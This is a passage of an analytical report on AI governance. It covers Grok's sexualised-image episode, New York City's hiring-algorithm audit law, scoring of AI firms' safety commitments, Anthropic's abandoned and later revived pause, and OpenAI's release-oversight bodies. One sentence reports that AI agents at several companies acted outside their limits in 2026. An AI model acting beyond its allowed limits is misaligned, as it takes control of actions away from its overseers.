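| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation |
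| 3 January | Musk warns of consequences for users who make illegal content |
| 5 January | Ofcom asks X to explain itself by 9 January |
| 8–9 January | Paywall on the Grok account |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | X announces technical measures; California opens an investigation |
| 20 January | Date xAI later gave in court for its stringent safeguards |

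Any of these events could have reduced requests. Users may have taken Musk's warning seriously, or lost interest in a craze that was more than a week old. The paywall also came near the height of the surge, so volume would probably have dropped soon anyway.

The change in who used the tool is better evidence of the paywall's effect than the fall in volume. Fading interest or fear of prosecution should have affected free and paying users alike, leaving the share of verified users near 22%. Instead it jumped to nearly 100%, which is hard to explain without a rule that treats the two groups differently. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the paywall shut most non-payers out of the public account and that this reduced the number of public images. The size of the reduction is much less certain, because the 78% figure comes from a count with little documentation.

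The evidence suggests that the technical measures together changed the kind of images people made with the tool. The share of sexualised images in the account's output fell far below any earlier measurement, and even subscribers, whom the paywall did not block, could no longer get the most common kind of picture from it. But the data can't separate the effect of the filter announced on 14 January from that of earlier, unannounced changes, and Reuters' tests did not show the same improvement in the private chatbot.

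The app would have been a poor comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate, even though the January paywall did not apply to it. Outsiders could not count its private images. Even with a count, people turned away by the paywall could move to the app and raise its volume, and subtracting that rise would make the paywall look more effective than it was.

This kind of displacement has happened before with deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) cites research on the rise of the website MrDeepfakes after Reddit removed its deepfakes forum, and describes how cryptocurrency payments took over when mainstream payment processors withdrew. Those users were committed, whereas many of the people using Grok in early January had probably joined in because it was free and took one reply, and such users are easier to deter. Public posting was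 also part of the harm, since it showed the altered picture to the victim and everyone else reading the thread. Someone who moved to the app could still make the picture but had to post it themselves.

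## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. It relies on employers to recognise that it applies to them, hire an auditor and publish the results, whereas X's paywall shut out non-payers automatically. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law is a documentation duty, because employers must measure and report on a tool but need not improve it.

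### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring and promotion, but not to ordinary software such as spreadsheets and junk email filters. In April 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, issued rules that narrowed its scope further. Under these rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law does not apply, for example, if a recruiter gives equal weight to a tool's ranking and a candidate's work experience.

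DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists three duties for employers that use a covered tool:

- An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences between the sexes and between racial and ethnic groups.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

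Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the total penalties an employer could face are hard to calculate.

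### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. Then:

impact ratio for Black applicants = 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

Some tools score applicants without selecting them. For those, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

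American federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example would have to advance 240 Black applicants to reach 0.8. A low ratio does not by itself prove that the employer broke discrimination law, since the employer may be able to show that the method measures something the job requires.

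Local Law 144 forbids employers from using a covered tool without an audit from the past year, but it does not set a minimum ratio. The employer in the example must publish the 0.67 but may keep using the tool in the same way. Under the city's guidance, employers need not act on an audit's results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

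### How many employers published an audit

About four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues looked for audits and notices. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers, and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

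The study counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) a notice. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates could differ for jobs such as shop or warehouse work.

These percentages are not compliance rates, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside it. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have an audit it prefers to keep private, or have published one somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach. The compliance rate would be 100% if only the 14 employers with published audits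 used covered tools, but about 10% if half of the 267 employers did.

A larger search did not find many more. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can deal with several tools or jobs. Some came from software vendors, which the law does not require to publish anything. The search found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, while more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because not all tracking software screens applicants in a way the law covers, but it would be surprising if only 2% of large companies used a covered tool.

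### What the audits contained

In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In the smaller set that Wright and colleagues had examined earlier, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The results differ partly because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. An audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53%. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially when an auditor compares a small group with whichever group did best.

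Missing data makes the ratios hard to interpret in either direction. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than had provided it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n*, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

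s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 270 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, giving women an impact ratio of 0.9. If the sex of another 400 applicants is unknown, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 19% to 48%. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.60.

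Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the applicants whose backgrounds are unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28% of ratios could be below 0.8. The audits therefore neither establish nor rule out disparities that would attract a regulator's attention.

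Many audits also contain little information about the employer that posted them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use "test data", and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so they had no connection with how the tool treats people. Over half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the law's definition and divides by the highest rate.

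The worst results may never have reached the public. In a companion to the study by Wright and colleagues, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. In their experience, many, if not most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. One employer took its report down before the Cornell students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

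### Enforcement by the city

The department has mostly waited for complaints, and it has received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the system was ineffective. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

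The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations. The department took the companies' names from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, so all 32 had published audits. The comparison is good evidence that the department missed faults in published audits, but it doesn't show how many employers should have published an audit and did not.

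In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak, because a department that rarely looks for violations will have little evidence of them. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office, whose expertise it had hardly used. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to study why complaints were so rare.

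Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and the department rarely uses it. The department's check of 32 companies suggests it can at least review published audits without waiting for a complaint. Requiring an employer to reveal how much weight it gives a tool's score would be a bigger step than reviewing published audits.

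Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still described stricter enforcement as a possibility if the department carried out the recommendations. The department became more aggressive that year under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from late November, reports a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms. The briefing cites Local Law 144 as one of the rules the department enforces on algorithms, but does not mention a penalty under it. Some penalties may have gone unnoticed, but there is no good evidence of any.

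### Did employers change, drop or repair their tools?

The clearest evidence that the law changed deployment comes from one of the 26 employers that completed Wright and colleagues' survey. This employer said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The statement is unverified, but if it is accurate, the law changed where the employer used its tools without changing the tools themselves. It does not show whether the recruiters who took over treated applicants more fairly.

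Other employers may have changed how they use their tools. According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several clients of a lawyer it quotes, White, set their audits aside after the April 2023 rules narrowed the law's scope. They said that people were involved enough in their decisions for the law not to apply. Some companies may have given recruiters more say to stay outside the law, which would be a change in deployment. Others may have just described what they were already doing, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference.

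Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues document an employer or vendor repairing a tool because of an audit, but repairs would be hard to detect from the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some of the later reports appeared to cover the same period as the earlier ones, and auditors did not consistently give version numbers for the tools. If an impact ratio rose from 0.7 to 0.85, the vendor might have fixed the tool, different people might have applied, or the auditor might have chosen different data.

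A difference-in-differences estimate would need impact ratios from before July 2023, for jobs in New York City and for similar jobs elsewhere. Employers did not have to publish these ratios before the law, and they still do not have to for jobs elsewhere. New York's audits might also lead a vendor to improve its tool for all its customers, which would be one of the law's more valuable effects. Ratios would then rise everywhere, and subtracting the change in other cities would remove the improvement from the estimate.

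Wright and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic than these results suggest. They think the law is most likely to work by making employers pause to measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. It has also created a market for auditors. These could be early steps towards better tools, but so far the changes are inside companies, where outsiders cannot see them.

### Three explanations for the weak result

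The best-supported explanation for the small number of audits is that employers can largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 of the 26 employers said the law did not apply to them, and the lawyers described how an employer can reach that conclusion. Two companies can use the same tool and have different duties because one says it gives the score less weight. However, only about 7% of the employers contacted completed the survey, and some of the 23 were probably right. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer says it uses the result, which would remove most of this discretion.

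Weak enforcement better explains why employers that accept they are covered might still not publish an audit, or might publish a poor one. If an employer had a 1% chance of paying the maximum penalty for one year-long violation, its expected cost would be $5,475. A published ratio of 0.67 could help an applicant sue for discrimination, so lawyers may reasonably advise such an employer not to publish. But enforcement is harder when employers control the facts that decide whether the law applies, so their discretion may have caused some of the department's inactivity.

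Because the law sets no technical standard, even perfect compliance by every employer would produce many more published ratios without requiring anyone to improve a tool, which would be means–ends decoupling. The law's designers were counting on outside pressure from applicants, who could avoid biased employers, and from regulators, who could act on bad results. Pressure from applicants is doubtful, since trained students given half an hour usually could not find an audit, and the reports did not explain the figures well enough to guide a decision.

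Legal pressure is a more plausible way to improve the tools. Since December 2025, New York State law has expressly allowed discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, without proof of intent. Federal policy has moved the other way. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The threat of a lawsuit could persuade an employer to repair its tool or to hide the audit, which costs less as long as the city rarely checks.

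Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. That would give employers with low ratios a reason to repair or drop their tools, but also a stronger reason to claim that the law does not cover them, or to choose pooled or test data that gives a higher ratio. Employers would also need a passing audit result to use a tool. That is a technical change, so any improvement that followed would not be evidence that documentation alone works.

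The department's expansion could help distinguish between these explanations. If it starts fining employers under the same scope rules and many more audits appear, weak enforcement was a large part of the problem. If employers respond mainly by claiming more human involvement, their discretion over scope was the bigger obstacle. Either way, repairs to the tools would remain hard to detect unless audits identified the version of the tool and used comparable data each year. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, and the study may provide some of the missing data.

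## Published safety commitments of AI developers

New York City wrote the audit law, though employers could largely decide whether it covered them. AI developers write their published safety commitments themselves or negotiate them with a government, and they usually also judge whether they have kept them. Most of these commitments are voluntary documentation duties, but a few also promise that the company will hold back a model under certain conditions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made such a promise in 2023, dropped it in February 2026 and announced a pause anyway nine months later.

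### From the White House to Seoul and back

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, sorts the commitments into product safety, system security and public trust. They included promises to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models can and cannot do. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

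At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on risk management, accountability and transparency. Safety frameworks are the core of these commitments, and twelve companies have published one. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was published before the summit.

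On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects. Outsiders should be able to see whether each company appoints an auditor and a committee, but that would not show whether the accord changed how the company deploys AI.

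### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the four researchers scored all 16 companies on every criterion, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, compared with about half expected from guessing. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to protect children that does not specify from what or how.

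Companies scored about 53% on average, ranging from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). They did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies earned none of the three points. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but the individual company scores average 17%.) Some of the 11 hardly develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them.

The six highest scores went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. If membership had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of the six members taking the top six places would be 1 in 8,008. This doesn't show that joining the forum made companies keep their promises, because the members include the largest model developers, which have more staff to write documentation and more reason to publish it. Companies also earned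 one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the forum, which could account for about 3 percentage points of the gap.

The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed in September, 69% against 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure which companies found the promises easy to make. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Estimating the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 and scores from similar companies that never signed.

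### Why published documents can mislead

The scores may understate what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights or what it has told a government. If two companies each keep 24 of the 30 promises, but one documents all 24 and the other only 12, they score 80% and 40%. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and New York's missing audits presented the same difficulty.

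The scores may also overstate what companies do in practice. On watermarking and related ways of tracing AI-made content, 14 companies scored 100%, many of them because they make no audio or image models that would need it. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other actions worked against them. Meta earned the child protection point for its partnerships with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can also describe a procedure in a document without following it.

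These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because both favor companies that publish a lot. Such companies get credit for more of what they do and are more likely to get credit for things they do badly. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how openly companies report than of how safely they behave.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI instead examined what companies' frameworks commit them to. It assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

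Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI concedes that low scores may be natural in a young field, since the older industries have had decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems. The gap between the best existing practice and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

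As with G42's risk committee, the evidence here concerns documents, not conduct. The scores show how much a framework would constrain a company that followed it to the letter. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so they could keep their word without ever taking those steps. It is also unclear who makes the final decision. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, so an outsider often couldn't tell whether the condition for acting had been met.

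SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Anthropic's policy is an unusually good case to study because the company made a fairly definite promise and publicly explained why it was withdrawing it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards and security the company would need at each. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures.

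*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the pledge had an exception from the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. This could easily happen in a race between several developers, but the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be binding.

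Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a higher level, because that would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

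The timing also raised suspicion, because the announcement came a day after the American defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to relax its safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract. According to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*, a source familiar with the matter denied any connection, and there is no good evidence of one.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned protection of its model weights against theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report. Under the new arrangement, the company could release a model even after publishing a report that concluded the risk was unacceptably high.

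Critics disagreed about how much the change mattered. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other, though he credited the company for announcing the change openly. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought that dropping the pledge made the release of a dangerous model more likely, but they were less worried than others because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They preferred an honest withdrawal to keeping the pledge and then using the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return.

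### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced restrictions on the company's model development and releases. Scripps News reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large dataset. After training any new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using that model to develop more capable ones.

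Anthropic delayed training because it wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the new model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from increasing the models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

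Much of this was under way or public before the announcement. Most of the 2026 dates in the table come from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy with the pause pledge |
| October 2024 | Version 2 broadens the exception |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3 drops the pledge |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model |
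| 26 October 2026 | Its share prospectus mentions a delay to training of more than a month |
| 9 November 2026 | It releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November 2026 | Its shares start trading |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei announces the pause in releases and the delay to training |

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original November date and will not see the day training starts. The prospectus partly answers this, because a company that misleads investors risks legal trouble, and the blog post accepts that Anthropic postponed something. However, the prospectus does not confirm the length of the delay or the reasons for it. Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume.

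Other critics thought the measures too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls them a step in the right direction but wants developers to pause AI research altogether while governments negotiate. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that delaying pretraining by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. If Anthropic applied the 14-day wait to every new model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a forecasting model that nobody can test yet, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. Still, it is plausible that postponing one stage of development by six weeks delays the final result by much less.

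The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends a law require. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already raised a broader objection in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly agrees, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a framework he wants Congress to make law.

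The pause in releases affects deployment most directly, since it keeps new models from the general public. It is a structural change while it lasts, but Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer models until the filters against misuse improve. If so, their release will depend on a technical change.

### Whether the promise affected decisions

Anthropic had a pause pledge for 29 months, and Williams and Freund mention no pause under it in their account of the policy. In the nine months after dropping the pledge, the company held back one model for about four months, delayed the training of another and paused general releases. If the pledge had been the main source of restraint, one would expect more such measures while it was in force than afterward.

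This comparison is weaker than it looks. The pledge applied only when safeguards fell behind capabilities, so if Anthropic always had adequate safeguards in time, it kept the pledge without ever pausing. Models were also much more capable in 2026, and public pressure to slow down had grown after AI agents at several companies acted outside their limits. Anthropic might have paused sooner, or for longer, if the pledge had still been in force.

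In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy after concluding that meeting some of the higher standards alone would be too burdensome. It could have accepted the burden instead. A promise that a company can rewrite whenever it becomes hard to keep does not bind the company as a contract would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. Many of the revisions were minor, but the company could make each of them without the consent of the people it had made the promise to.

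The pledge may still have had some influence. Anthropic complained that it discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a higher level, which would make no sense if everyone there expected to ignore the pledge. Anthropic also lost some trust by withdrawing the pledge, which suggests it would have lost more by breaking it without warning. The pledge probably made some decisions harder, but there is no public record of a release date that moved because of it.

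Anthropic's reasoning in February also does not explain its November decision very well. It had said a unilateral pause made little sense while competitors kept training models, but they were still training models when it delayed its own. Anthropic may by then have had enough of a lead to delay briefly. Williams and Freund point out that under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, and Karpf thought it was ahead by September. If so, the company's competitive position affected its decision more than the wording of its policy did.

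Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is a small comparison, because outsiders can see whether the company keeps it. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and in October it agreed to an independent evaluation by METR, a non-profit that studies AI safety. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same promise, has provided full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The commitment seems to have changed Anthropic's behavior within weeks, though by less than the company had promised.

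### Preparing staff and informing laws

Defenders of written commitments argue that these commitments have effects long before a company has to stop a release. A company that has said which safeguards a future model will need can hire people and build tests in advance. Anthropic describes the safety goals published in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as a "forcing function" that helps departments work together.

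There is some evidence that published commitments affect what developers do. Anthropic put in place the stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that its early policy called for, and it has kept them since dropping the pledge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a more recent example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around those safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outside participants in its reward programme did. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of reward programmes run between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early.

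Anthropic chose this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. It also had commercial and legal reasons to improve its tests, so it might have built the system without a public deadline. But the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed, and the company had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of success. This goal is therefore better evidence than one such as launching a research project, which Anthropic reported achieving in April. If the deadline did speed up the work, the commitment had an effect by producing a technical change.

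The evidence that commitments have influenced legislation is stronger. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund consider such frameworks a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules for the most capable models. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. European developers can show they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the regulator a framework that meets set criteria. Legislators might have regulated AI without these examples, but they would probably have written different laws.

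Outsiders can hold a company to an enforceable framework, which they could not do with Anthropic's original pledge. But California's maximum penalty for one violation is small, at about a millionth of Anthropic's market value of $1.3 trillion in late November, and SaferAI says it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises also has a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its most ambitious goals are in the voluntary documents, where it calls them "no hard commitments".

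## Who may stop a release at OpenAI

Anthropic's pledge described when the company should pause, but someone must also have the authority to order a pause. OpenAI has given this kind of authority to several bodies over the years, and in 2026 it paused training twice and held back a finished model. There is good public evidence about what these bodies were allowed to do, but very little about whether they had any part in those decisions.

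### The bodies and their powers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controls the company that builds and sells the models.

| Body | What it could stop | What it was told |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety board with Microsoft | Either company's release of a major new OpenAI model | What the two companies submitted for review |
| Board of the nonprofit | In principle anything, since it could dismiss the chief executive | Mainly what executives reported |
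| Safety and Security Committee, from September 2024 | The release of a model or system | Briefings, and reports it could demand from executives |
| The same committee, from October 2025 | The same, now under an agreement with two states | Also whatever the company's directors receive, through its chair |

The Safety and Security Committee started out weaker than the table suggests. When the board created it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations, and its leaders included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) mentions the resulting concern that the company was policing itself. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, became its chair.

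OpenAI then tried to reduce the nonprofit's control over the company. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring, the December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit to do philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan. OpenAI backed down in 2025 and kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

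Both attorneys general attached conditions. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them for one state, and OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) for the other. These conditions matter most for releases:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and may halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
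- A contract gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

On paper this added little to the committee's power, since the memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice". The main additions were the chair's access to information and the possibility of outside enforcement. Disputes over the California memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. OpenAI must warn the state before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it has no specific duty to report when the committee uses that authority or decides not to. If executives keep a problem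 from the company's directors, the chair will not hear of it either unless the committee asks.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Such evidence is hard to find, although the nonprofit's board had made one dramatic attempt to use its power.

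### GPT-4 in India and the removal of Sam Altman

The joint board with Microsoft failed its best-known test in late 2022, when Microsoft tried out an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode publicly in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had involved any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had and that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

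Microsoft therefore made this decision alone, and some users got the model earlier than the rule allowed. This is a clear but small case of policy–practice decoupling. It shows that the joint board could stop a release only if someone told the board about it. One limited trial is not enough to conclude that the companies routinely bypassed the board.

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board.

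An internal memo quoted by Engadget gave "a breakdown in communication" as the reason for the directors' decision, although many people had assumed it was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board had too little information to use its almost unlimited formal power on a particular model. The directors never published the evidence behind their decision, and no model is known to have been released later, or to fewer people, because of the decision.

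The episode also showed that the board could dismiss the chief executive but could not run the company if the staff left with him. A narrower order, such as delaying one model by a month, would have given employees much less reason to revolt. The Safety and Security Committee can now give such orders, so the board's failure in 2023 is only weak evidence about how the committee would fare.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires and what it allows

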